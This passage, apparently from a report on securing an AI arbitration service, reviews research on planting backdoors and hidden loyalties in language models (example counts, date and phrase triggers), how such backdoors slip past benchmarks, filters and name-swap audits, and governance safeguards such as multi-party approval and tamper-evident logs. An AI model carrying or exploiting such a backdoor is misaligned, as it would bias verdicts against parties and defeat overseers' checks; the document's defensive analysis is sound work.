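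Several teams have since tried more complicated behaviours. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 fine-tunings of a 4-billion-parameter model to make it take a hidden extra action once the date reached a chosen year. The number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but more were needed. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 planted examples, and it took hold regularly only with about 1,000 or more. Clean examples helped the attacker keep the backdoor hidden. When planted examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often took the extra action without the trigger, which made it easy to catch.

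Lamerton and Roger found an even larger gap within one study. They needed fewer than 900 training examples to install a fixed response to a fixed phrase. To install a narrow loyalty to one politician, they used a training file of about 60,000 conversations, and the loyalty still appeared in only about 70% of the conversations that should have triggered it.

Instruction training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted documents in the general training data of three models, then trained each on clean data to operate a computer. The planted documents made up 0.1% of the text, and the trigger was an ordinary expression that could occur in a user's request. Each model had 32 attempts per request, and the attack succeeded if at least one attempt produced the attacker's command. The success rate was 13.1% for the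 model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion.

With the planted material cut to 2,500 documents and a rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on only 1.4% of requests. Souly and colleagues had needed a tenth as many documents for a much stronger effect, although the 1.4% figure comes from a single training run.

In the closest test of favouritism, Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then checked whether the model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The planted text produced a clear preference, but clean instruction training weakened it. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, which had 65 million parameters, and less than 15% remained in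 one with 709 million.

In this test the larger models were harder to influence, whereas Hu and colleagues found the opposite. One possible reason is that instruction training includes many ordinary questions, which may remove a general preference, but almost never includes a backdoor's trigger. The models were tiny by current standards and neither team tested verdicts, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, a judge's builder should worry about the public web mainly as a source of backdoors, and about biased verdicts mainly in the specialised training, because little later training would correct them.

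Planting 750 false awards in a specialised collection of 1,500 would be very hard to hide, but the builder shouldn't rely on this. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 planted examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that decides whether text is acceptable. A judge that picks which of two parties wins may be closer to such a classifier than to a model that operates a computer.

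### A record that a frequent litigant can shape

If the judge learns from past awards, Northgate can bias that training without planting data by settling the claims it expects to lose. Suppose customers bring 200 claims against the company, and it deserves to win half of them. If every claim goes to an award, the record contains 100 wins and 100 losses for Northgate. If Northgate settles 80 of the claims it expects to lose, the record contains 100 wins and 20 losses, a win rate of 83%.

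A model trained on this record may learn that builders like Northgate usually win. Every award is genuine and correctly decided, so checking for forgeries would find nothing. Removing the company's name before training helps only partly, because its standard contract and usual arguments identify it almost as well.

In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter described how frequent litigants can settle the cases likely to produce an unfavourable precedent and fight the ones likely to produce a good one. A human arbitrator who reads the awards may know that these litigants tend to settle their weak cases, but a model trained only on awards has no examples of the settled cases.

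Settlements often suit both sides, so the provider can't reasonably forbid them, but it can record how many cases each frequent party settles. In the example, it could count each of Northgate's 20 losses five times during training to restore the balance. This works only if the 20 resemble the 80 that settled, and they may not, since Northgate presumably fought those 20 because it thought it could win. The provider could instead pay human arbitrators to decide a sample of the settled cases, with the parties' permission, and add those decisions to the training data. This would cost more but correct the balance better.

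A judge that learns from its own decisions can also amplify its errors. Suppose claimants deserve to win 50% of cases, but the first version of the judge lets them win 52%. A second version trained only on those verdicts will learn that 52% is normal, and nothing in its training data will correct the error. If the flaw that caused the first error adds another 2 points at each retraining, the fifth version will let claimants win 60%.

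If reviewers approve most of the model's drafts as written, the record will consist largely of the model's own work, even if a person signs each award. The provider should therefore have people decide a random share of cases without seeing a draft, and train new versions mainly on those decisions.

### Controlling what goes into the training data

*AI Integrity* and Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommend similar safeguards. Forethought, a research organisation, calls its agenda a rough note. Both mainly address much larger dangers than biased awards, such as a secretly loyal AI that helps someone seize power, but the safeguards also suit a judge model.

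The first protection is a provenance record for each item of training data, including who added it. Forethought's preferred plan is for companies to keep a tamper-proof record of all training data, examine the finished model, and prevent anyone from swapping it for another. Forethought suspects that leading developers currently only examine the model. No experiment shows how much poisoning such a record would prevent. Like a signature on evidence, the record can't show that a document is truthful, but it stops people from adding data unnoticed.

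A full record is a major engineering project for general training data, but it takes far less work for 1,500 awards. If a clerk takes 20 minutes to compare each training file with the signed original, the whole collection takes 500 hours.

Filtering is harder, because an attacker may need only a few hundred documents to get through. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that a filter that catches 99.9% of planted text would force the attacker to supply 1,000 times as much, which would still be less than 0.0003% of the training data for a very large model. Such a filter would still help, because the attacker has to place all those documents somewhere. If a developer added it to the filters that Graf and colleagues studied, the attacker would have to try 190 million web pages instead of 190,000. However, an attacker who can test documents against the filter will use only the ones that pass, so the filter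 will no longer catch 99.9% of what they plant.

Lamerton and Roger provide some evidence that filtering can work. They had a language model rate 100 random conversations from each of three training sets on a five-point scale of concern.

| Share of data planted | Conversations with the highest rating | Of these, planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These numbers are very small. In the first row, a sample of 100 should contain about 12 planted conversations, so the monitor probably gave its highest rating to fewer than half of them. The planted conversations also encouraged extreme acts such as political violence. An award that leans slightly towards Northgate would be much harder to spot.

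Some planted data can't be recognised one item at a time. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used a model instructed to answer in German to write 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, and every request for them included the name Michael. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 clean lists, whose requests included another name or no name, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

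The proposed explanation is that a model needs clean examples for contrast to learn that the trigger matters, and it has none when every example contains the trigger. An auditor who tests a suspicious batch of awards by training a model on it alone could therefore wrongly clear the batch, so the test has to use the full mixture of clean and suspicious examples.

The last safeguard in this group is approval before retraining. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person authorise any change to a dataset and any release of a new model. The evidence comes from ordinary security practice, not from experiments on poisoning. But this safeguard takes little effort and makes it harder for a single employee to alter the model, although guarding against insiders requires further controls.

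The people who approve an update need to see how it changes the judge's verdicts, as well as a list of files. The provider can keep 1,000 reference cases that it never uses for training and run the old and new versions of the judge on them. Suppose the new version reverses 30 verdicts, and 24 of the reversals favour builders. If reversals were equally likely to help either side, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 700 updates, so the approvers should find out why it happened before they release the new version.

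### Examining the finished model

Standard ability tests are of little use for detecting planted data. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Pallakonda and colleagues found that 18 benchmarks, including safety tests, didn't reveal their backdoor.

They had more success by running the model with unusually high randomness, which sometimes made the hidden action appear without its trigger. This works when the auditor can recognise the bad behaviour on sight, as with an unexplained data transfer, but a wrong verdict for Northgate is harder to recognise.

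Examining a model's internals looks more promising for detecting backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could detect backdoors from the internal activity of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that a trigger can be read from the changes fine-tuning makes to a model. Pallakonda and colleagues detected their backdoor by comparing the suspect model's parameters with those of a clean model trained the same way.

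In all three, the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves. An attacker who knows these methods may be able to design backdoors that evade them. Forethought lists as an open question whether examining a model's internals can reliably reveal a hidden loyalty when the auditor doesn't know its trigger. An arbitration provider that rents a commercial model can't inspect its parameters, so it would have to ask the developer for the results or use a model with published parameters.

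Tong and colleagues tested a way to weaken a backdoor without finding it. They averaged the parameters of separately trained judge models, which cut the attack's success to nearly zero without lowering the quality of the scores. The judges were small, and averaging might not remove the backdoor if two models were trained on the same poisoned awards, so a provider should use it in addition to other defenses.

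### Exchanging the parties' names

A provider can check for general bias without access to the model's internals. It takes a case between Northgate and another company, Kestrel, and swaps the two names everywhere in a copy, including in letterheads and email addresses. The facts, the arguments and the order of the documents stay the same. A claimant that deserves to win should win under either name.

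Suppose a side wins 2 percentage points more often when it is called Northgate than when it is called Kestrel. Over 500 disputes, Northgate would win about ten more awards than Kestrel would have in its place, worth $200,000 at $20,000 each. To detect this, the auditor counts the pairs in which Northgate wins both versions and subtracts the pairs in which it loses both. A fair judge's verdicts vary from run to run, so it will sometimes produce both kinds of pair, but it should produce them in roughly equal numbers.

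The sample needed is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × *s* / *t*²

Here *n* is the number of pairs, *t* is the tilt, and *s* is the share of pairs in which swapping the names changes whether the claimant or the respondent wins. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real tilt and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Share of pairs that change | Pairs needed for a 2-point tilt | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
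| 5% | About 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% | About 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 20% | About 3,900 | 7,800 |

With 2,000 pairs and a 10% share, Northgate would win both versions in about 120 pairs and lose both in about 80. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 28. If the auditor compared verdicts in unrelated cases instead, the test would need nearly 20,000 verdicts, because differences in the cases' merits affect verdicts far more than a name does.

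If the provider tests 50 companies at this level, it should expect two or three false alarms even from a fair judge, so it should confirm any positive result on new cases before acting on it.

A backdoor would probably escape this check. If the trigger is a project code that appears in none of the test files, the judge will decide every pair fairly. Even if a test file contains the code, exchanging the names doesn't move it, so if it is in the claimant's submission, the claimant wins both versions and the pair looks consistent. A trigger tied to a future date, like the one in *SilentCall*, would have no effect until that date.

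The fact form from the oven dispute offers some protection, because it has no field for a project code. But a trigger can also consist of ordinary facts, such as a claim for one particular sum. To look for such triggers, the auditor can take real cases that Northgate has won, change details that shouldn't affect the verdict one at a time, and see whether any verdict changes.

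## Limiting what operators and suppliers can change

Checks on training data protect a judge model only while the people who run the checks are honest and in control. The clerk who compares training files with signed awards answers to a supervisor and an employer, and the employer rents its model and servers from other companies. Any of these people or companies may be able to undo the safeguards.

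### Five powers and how an adversary gets them

In the arbitration service that heard the oven dispute, people hold at least five powers that could decide a case.

| Power | How its holder could help the oven's supplier |
|---|---|
| Edit the judge's instructions | Tell the model to give no weight to tests that a buyer carried out |
| Replace the model | Install a version that favours equipment suppliers |
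| Choose data sources | Accept reports from a laboratory that the supplier pays |
| Hold keys | Release the money to the supplier whatever the verdict |
| Pause or override | Suspend the case until the bakery gives up, or reverse the award |

Some of these powers are more dangerous together. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious set of instructions could contain the trigger for a backdoor that somebody planted earlier. The backdoor would then be active in every case that used those instructions.

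An adversary can bribe the person who holds a power, threaten them, deceive them, obtain a court order against them, or take over the company they work for. All five methods work on any power in the table. Honesty protects against bribes, but an honest person can still be deceived or compelled by a court order. In 2013 a US court ordered Lavabit, an encrypted email provider, to hand over the key that protected all its customers, although investigators wanted access to only one account. The owner closed the service and could not legally explain why.

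### An unauthorised edit to Grok

Early on May 14, 2025, somebody changed the instructions that xAI's chatbot Grok receives before it answers users on the social network X. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to people who had asked about something else. According to IT-Online, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that the company had given the same explanation for an incident in February.

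xAI responded by publishing Grok's instructions so that the public could comment on each change. It also promised safeguards to stop employees from changing them without a review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it didn't say what had happened to the personnel involved.

Users noticed this edit because the replies were so out of place. An instruction to favour the seller when a delivery date is in doubt would be much harder to spot.

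### Bribes for Chicago's traffic cameras

Chicago's red-light cameras photograph cars that run a light, and their owners get tickets. Between 2004 and 2008 the city paid Redflex Traffic Systems about $25 million to install and maintain 136 camera systems and help review the violations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. John Bills, the city official who managed the programme, also sat on the committee that evaluated the contractors.

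The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former City of Chicago Transportation Official Sentenced to Ten Years for Corruption* describes how Redflex paid Bills through his friend Martin O'Malley. Redflex hired O'Malley as a contractor and gave him bonuses as the city added cameras. O'Malley passed much of the money on to Bills, often in envelopes over restaurant meals, and bought a condo in Arizona that Bills used as his own. The arrangement lasted from about 2003 to 2011 and helped Redflex win contracts that WBEZ's *Ex-Chicago Official Gets 10 Years In Red-Light Camera Case* values at $100 million. Redflex's chief executive, Karen Finley, was sentenced to 30 months in prison and O'Malley to six months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Redflex CEO Sentenced To 30 Months For Corruption*.

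The convictions concerned contracts, not individual tickets. Redflex earned more by having more cameras, so it did not need to corrupt their decisions, and an auditor who checked a sample of tickets would have found nothing wrong.

Taking away Bills's vote didn't solve the problem. In 2007, as a non-voting adviser to the committee, he still helped make sure the tender's terms favoured Redflex. A complaint from a rival company did stop one contract, which Redflex had won without competition. The rival had a commercial reason to look closely, and it found out in time to object.

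### The secret owners of Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to some 120 countries, according to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm*. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company, and it exported machines whose encryption the two agencies could break.

Checking who owned Crypto AG would not have helped a customer much, because even the Swiss federal police, who investigated in 1994 and 1995, had to stop without establishing the ownership. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known who the owners were since the autumn of 1993 but kept this from the responsible ministers, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee.

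The committee believes that Crypto AG never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect the equipment and influence its design. It concludes that the government shouldn't buy encryption from foreign suppliers, because only suppliers that develop and manufacture in Switzerland allow such access.

That conclusion puts too much weight on nationality, because buying from a domestic supplier helps only if the buyer inspects the equipment. The committee also learned that a second Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure equipment to the federal government, which discovered the problem sometime between 2002 and 2008. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) recounts that the Swiss broadcaster SRF later identified the company as Omnisec.

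An arbitration service that rents its judge model should therefore negotiate the right to inspect it, although a hidden loyalty in a model may be harder to find than a weak cipher. The contract should also require the supplier to announce any change of ownership, and let the service end the contract before the new owner can update the model.

### Three genuine signatures at Bybit

On February 21, 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's wallets. Transfers required several signatures, and three of the six signers approved this one, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). Their signatures were valid, but the transaction they signed gave thieves control of the wallet, and the thieves took about $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes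 the theft to North Korea.

The thieves tricked the signers, so they didn't have to bribe or threaten them. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that the thieves deceived a developer at Safe{Wallet}, the outside company whose web page Bybit used for approvals, and worked their way from his computer into the company's systems. They then altered the page so that it behaved differently only for Bybit. The signers saw the transfer they expected but approved something else. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out that all the signers used the same page. The second and third signatures therefore added no real check.

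The Wilson Center suggests several measures that could have prevented the theft. Bybit could have simulated the transaction to see what it would do, or checked the raw data without relying on the web page. A delay on large withdrawals would have given Bybit time to notice and freeze the funds.

### Giving the enforcer something to lose

People choose whether to take a bribe, so an employer can try to make taking one less worthwhile. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would lose the higher pay if they were caught.

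As with any other attack, taking a bribe doesn't pay if *dF*, the chance of detection times the resulting loss, is at least as large as the gain. With a 10% chance of detection, deterring a $1 million bribe requires a loss of at least $10 million. This assumes that a caught employee keeps the money. If the authorities confiscate it, the required loss is (1 − *d*)/*d* times the bribe, or $9 million. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* uses this second version.

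Few employees have that much to lose. If a job pays $20,000 a year more than the alternatives and the employee expects to keep it for 20 years, dismissal costs $400,000. The threat of dismissal then deters bribes of up to $40,000 if the chance of detection is 10%, and up to $200,000 if it is 50%, so better detection is probably a more realistic goal than enormous salaries. Suppliers can stake more than individuals can, for example by posting a $10 million bond.

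Becker and Stigler also suggested that the employer could recover the extra pay by charging people a fee to take the job. The fee works like a deposit that honest employees earn back over their careers. Olken objects that a high fee tempts the employer to dismiss people without cause, since it can then charge their replacements the same fee. A neutral third party could hold the money and decide when an employee forfeits it.

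Field studies that Olken describes partly support the theory. In his own experiment in Indonesia, he raised the chance of a government audit of village road projects from 4% to 100%. The missing share of spending on the main items fell from about 28% to 19%. The auditors mostly found faulty paperwork, which isn't proof of theft, so detection didn't guarantee punishment. Audited villages also gave more of the project jobs to officials' relatives, a practice the auditors didn't examine.

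Di Tella and Schargrodsky studied what hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for identical supplies during a crackdown on corruption that began in 1996. Prices fell by about 15% while monitoring was at its most intense. Better pay for purchasing officers was associated with lower prices only after monitoring had eased. This fits the theory that extra pay does little if nobody is checking and isn't much needed if detection is almost certain.

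### Requiring several approvals

An employer can raise the chance of detection by dividing a power among several people. In a *k*-of-*n* scheme, a change takes effect only if *k* of the *n* authorised people approve it. An attacker who needs three approvals has to approach at least three people. If each of three people independently has a 20% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

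The table shows how this changes with the number of approvals required from a group of five. In the last column, each person is assumed to be unavailable 10% of the time.

| Approvals required | Chance that someone reports the attacker | Refusals that block a change | Chance that enough people are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5 | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 36% | 4 | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 49% | 3 | 99% |
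| 4 | 59% | 2 | 92% |
| 5 | 67% | 1 | 59% |

Requiring three people also makes each of them harder to bribe. Someone who accepts now faces a 36% chance that at least one of the other two reports the scheme. If a report leads to punishment, a loss of about $2.8 million is enough to deter a $1 million bribe. The attacker also has to pay three bribes.

Some people will refuse without telling anyone, which makes the attack harder still. If half of those approached accept, 30% refuse quietly and 20% report the attempt, the attacker's chance of getting three approvals from the five without being reported drops from 51% to about 31%.

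A three-of-five scheme also lets three refusals block a legitimate change, such as a repair to a flaw that someone is already exploiting. An adversary who benefits from the flaw may find refusals easier to buy than approvals, because a refusal looks like caution.

### Approvers who aren't independent

The 49% figure depends on the attacker having to win over three people separately. If they share an employer, a director may be able to order all three to approve. The attacker then has to win over only the director, and the chance of a report falls back to 20%. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about executives, who can often override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review.

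Approvers who use the same interface can all be deceived by the same false page. As happened at Bybit, none of them will report the attack, because none will know about it. Approvers who live under the same government may all receive the same court order, which may forbid them to tell anyone.

A service should therefore choose approvers from different organisations and, if the stakes justify it, different countries. Each should examine the proposed change on their own equipment, using software from a different supplier. For a model update, each approver can compute the file's fingerprint and check that it matches that of the version that passed the tests. Banerjee and Aarne recommend such checks to guard against someone swapping in a poisoned model after approval.

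Outside approvers cost money and know less about the system than the service's engineers do. If they can't understand a change, they will probably sign whatever the engineers recommend, which in effect makes the engineers the only approvers. Each request therefore needs a plain description of what will change and the results from the reference cases.

### Separate duties, public notice and delay

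Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $285 million on April 1, 2026, even though changing its administrator required more than one person's approval. The research firm Four Pillars reports that any two of five people could approve the change, which then took effect immediately. The attacker apparently persuaded two of them to sign approvals they thought were routine, and kept the signed approvals until the day of the theft.

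Once in control, the attacker could get a nearly worthless token accepted as collateral, choose the source of its price and remove the limits on withdrawals in a single step. The main vaults were empty about ten seconds after the first withdrawal, according to The Hacker News (2026). Drift issued its first public warning about two hours after the attack began, according to Four Pillars. Drift's software worked as designed, and several firms had audited it, but the audits didn't cover who had control over it.

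Separation of duties would have made the theft harder. If one group accepts new collateral, another chooses price sources and a third sets withdrawal limits, an attacker has to gain control of all three. In Chicago, the same principle would have kept the manager of the camera programme off the committee that chose its contractor. Small organisations struggle with this because they have too few people, and may have to give one engineer access to everything during an outage at night. That access should expire within hours, and somebody else should review its use the next day.

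Approvals should expire too. If a signature is valid for only 24 hours, an attacker can't collect signatures gradually and use them later. Any change to the group of approvers should also cancel pending approvals.

A delay between approving a change and putting it into effect gives people a chance to discover that they approved the wrong thing. Four Pillars recommends at least 48 hours for important changes. An arbitration service can usually wait longer than an exchange, perhaps two weeks, because few improvements to its rules are urgent. Delaying the execution of a verdict is a separate safeguard that protects only that case.

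During the delay, the service should publish the exact wording of the proposed change and notify frequent users on both sides. These users have the same reason to read it as Redflex's rival had in Chicago. The service also has to say who can stop the change if an objection is sound. Publishing the judge's full instructions may help parties tailor their submissions, so the service might show the most sensitive passages only to outside auditors.

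Urgent repairs can't wait two weeks, and a public notice would tell attackers about the flaw. Every delay therefore needs an emergency exception, which attackers will try to exploit first. The safest exceptions only restrict what the system can do, for example by pausing payments or restoring the last approved version. Installing anything new in an emergency should require more approvals than usual, and the repair should expire unless it later passes the normal process.

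Someone also has to be ready to use emergency powers. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, could have frozen some of the money stolen from Drift, but according to Four Pillars it took no action in the hours after the attack. Four Pillars considers criticism of the delay legitimate, but notes that others have long objected to Circle having this power at all. An arbitration service can reduce such arguments by writing down in advance who is on call and what justifies a pause. A pause should also end automatically, or a dishonest manager could use it to hold up an inconvenient case indefinitely.

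### Logs that an administrator can't rewrite

A log of every change helps investigators only if the person under investigation can't edit it. Each entry can include the fingerprint of the entry before it. If an administrator alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. The administrator could recalculate every later entry to hide this, so the service should send the latest fingerprint to several outsiders each day. Rewriting older entries would then produce fingerprints that don't match the outsiders' copies.

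Banerjee and Aarne also recommend storage in which records can't be changed once written. They want the log to show who approved each release, what tests were run beforehand and how the model was meant to behave. They acknowledge that many of these controls slow developers down, which discourages companies from adopting them.

Even a perfect log records only the actions that pass through it. Someone with direct access to a server may be able to change the model without creating an entry, so the service has to compare the running system with the log from time to time.

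Even when other changes are restricted, operators can usually still delete records, and this power is easy to abuse. Between 2011 and 2014, the Swiss intelligence service destroyed correspondence with foreign partners, which its rules required it to keep. The parliamentary inquiry into Crypto AG relied heavily on older files that had survived in a converted military bunker. Privacy law may require an arbitration service to erase a party's personal details, but the service can store those details separately and keep only their cryptographic fingerprint in the log.

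### People who report what they see

The earlier calculation assumed that each person involved had a 20% chance of reporting the attack, but that figure depends on how safe it is to report. If whistleblower protection raised it to 40%, an attacker who needed three people would face a 78% chance of exposure instead of 49%, with no change to the software.

Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, in 1992 on suspicion of spying and imprisoned him for nine months. He did not know who really owned the company. Crypto AG dismissed him after his release, and he then spoke publicly about his suspicions of the company, which led to the police investigation that ended inconclusively.

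Employees of an arbitration service and its suppliers need a way to report concerns to someone outside their company, such as the independent auditor. Their contracts should forbid retaliation and state that no confidentiality clause covers such reports. A reward may help, but a large one gives people a reason to frame a colleague, so the auditor should look for evidence before anyone loses a job. These protections are weakest against governments, because a secrecy order can override any contract. This is another reason to have an approver in a different country.

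### A table of powers for an arbitration service

In the example below, the hypothetical service with 10,000 disputes a year has five approvers: a manager at the service, an outside auditor, a representative of frequent claimants, a representative of frequent respondents and a retired judge in another country.

The power to change the table needs the strongest protection, since an attacker who could cut every delay to zero could easily get past the other protections. Any proposal to shorten a delay therefore takes effect only after the existing delay has passed. An urgent repair needs four approvals. About one time in twelve, fewer than four approvers will be available, and the service will stay paused until a fourth can be reached.

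| Power | Holder | Required approvals | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the rules or the judge's instructions | Legal team | 3 of 5 | 14 days after public notice |
| Replace or update the model | Technical team | 3 of 5, after a comparison of verdicts on the reference cases | 14 days after public notice |
| Add or change a data source | Evidence team | 3 of 5 | 14 days after public notice |
| Make a payment that doesn't follow from a signed award | Finance team | 3 of 5 | 48 hours |
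| Set aside an award and send the case to a new arbitrator | Outside auditor | 2 of the other 4 | None, but both parties receive the reasons the same day |
| Pause the system | Manager on call | None | None; ends after 72 hours unless 3 of 5 renew it |
| Restore the last approved version | Engineer on call | 1 of 5 | None |
| Install an urgent repair | Technical team | 4 of 5 | None; lapses after 14 days without normal approval |
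| Change the approvers or anything in this table | Board of directors | 4 of 5 | 30 days after public notice |
| Edit or delete log entries | Nobody | Not possible | Not applicable |

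## Using panels, votes and appeals to catch corrupted decisions

Even when no single person can change the system, a forged report or an undiscovered backdoor may produce a corrupted award. A review by other AI models, a crowd of voters or a human can catch some of these awards before they are paid, but only if the reviewers don't share the first judge's mistakes and aren't controlled by the same adversary.

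### Five judges that err together

Suppose five AI judges each decide 10% of cases wrongly, and the majority verdict stands. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in only 0.9% of cases. Now suppose that in half of all cases the five judges vote identically, with a 10% chance of being wrong, and in the other half their errors are independent. The majority is then wrong in 5.4% of cases (half of 10% plus half of 0.9%), so adding four judges to the first cuts the error rate by slightly less than half.

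Models from different developers tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Pairs of more accurate models matched more often, even when different companies had built them.

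Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is approximately

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges can't raise this figure above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

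The table compares majority votes with the best single judge in Kohli's tests and in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which is closer to arbitration.

| Test | Judges | Majority vote correct | Best single judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between sentences, first collection | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relation between sentences, second collection | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
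| More plausible explanation of events | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two AI answers | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a vote couldn't identify which model to trust. When models answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

The comparison slightly favors the single judge, because nobody knows which judge is best until someone has marked the answers. Some of Kohli's sentences are also ambiguous, so some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only about 2.7 votes.

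A designer might hope to fix this by choosing models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much it helps. If each of two judges accepts a false claim with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *r*, both accept it with probability

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If two judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. In one of the researchers' tests on 15 open models, the correlation between judges' errors averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. At a 10% error rate, choosing judges from different families would therefore reduce the joint error from 4.2% to 3.3%. The measured joint errors were 9.8% within a family and 8.9% across families, and a second method gave a slight difference in the opposite direction. Replacing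 a judge with a more accurate one therefore seems a better use of money than replacing it with one from a different family.

No voting rule can help when every judge is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models and found 17 (5.2%) that every model got wrong.

These studies measured errors that nobody was trying to cause. An attacker can look for a submission that fools most of the panel, and in the earlier experiments on prompt injection, wording developed against one model often worked on others. A panel still makes the attacker's task harder, and disagreement within it is a useful sign of possible error. Kohli's judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9% of those, compared with 37% of the rest. A service could send split verdicts to a person, but it shouldn't assume that a unanimous verdict is correct.

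Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that works without knowing the correct answers. The auditor asks each judge, in separate questions, whether the supplier kept the contract and whether it broke the contract. If two judges answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. But a judge with a planted preference for the supplier would pass this check, because it would answer both questions consistently.

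### Agreeing without a trusted counter

If a trusted clerk collects the votes of five judges, three honest judges are enough to outvote the other two. Without a trusted clerk, the members must agree by exchanging messages, which is harder because a dishonest member can tell one colleague that it votes for the bakery and another that it votes for the supplier. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that a group of three can't withstand one member who lies this way. A group generally needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to withstand *f* members that behave arbitrarily.

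If messages can take any length of time, a panel needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to withstand *f* faulty ones. The faulty members may never reply, so a panel of *n* has to act once *n* − *f* members have voted the same way. Any two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* members. If more than *f* members belong to both, at least one of them is honest and won't have voted for two different verdicts. Guaranteeing that overlap requires *n* − 2*f* > *f*, so *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1. A panel of four can therefore withstand one faulty member, and a panel of seven can withstand two.

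A smaller group can be enough if messages always arrive within a known time and carry signatures that expose a member who sends conflicting votes. If a trusted clerk counts the votes, 2*f* + 1 members are enough, as with the thermometers. An arbitration service with a single operator usually has such a clerk, so it gains more from protecting the count than from adding members.

The rule also assumes that no more than *f* members are faulty, which is a poor assumption if they all run the same model. It guarantees that the honest members reach the same verdict, but not that the verdict is correct. If four copies of a judge have the same backdoor, they will all reach the same wrong verdict.

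### How UMA settles a disputed bet

When no official number can settle a bet, Polymarket relies on UMA, a system in which holders of a crypto token vote on what happened. Polymarket's *Resolution* describes the procedure.

1. Somebody proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone can challenge the proposal within two hours by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the contract pays out.
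3. A challenge leads to a second proposal. If somebody challenges that one too, the dispute goes to a vote.
4. The two sides submit evidence in an online chat for 24 to 48 hours.
5. Token holders vote for about 48 hours, and each vote counts in proportion to the holder's tokens.

The winner of a dispute gets their bond back plus half of the loser's. A challenger with no bet therefore gains $375 or loses $750, and should challenge only if they are more than two-thirds sure of winning. Someone who would also gain $5,000 from a reversal should challenge if their chance of winning is above about 12%. The system relies on traders with money at stake to catch wrong proposals, and they will also challenge many correct ones.

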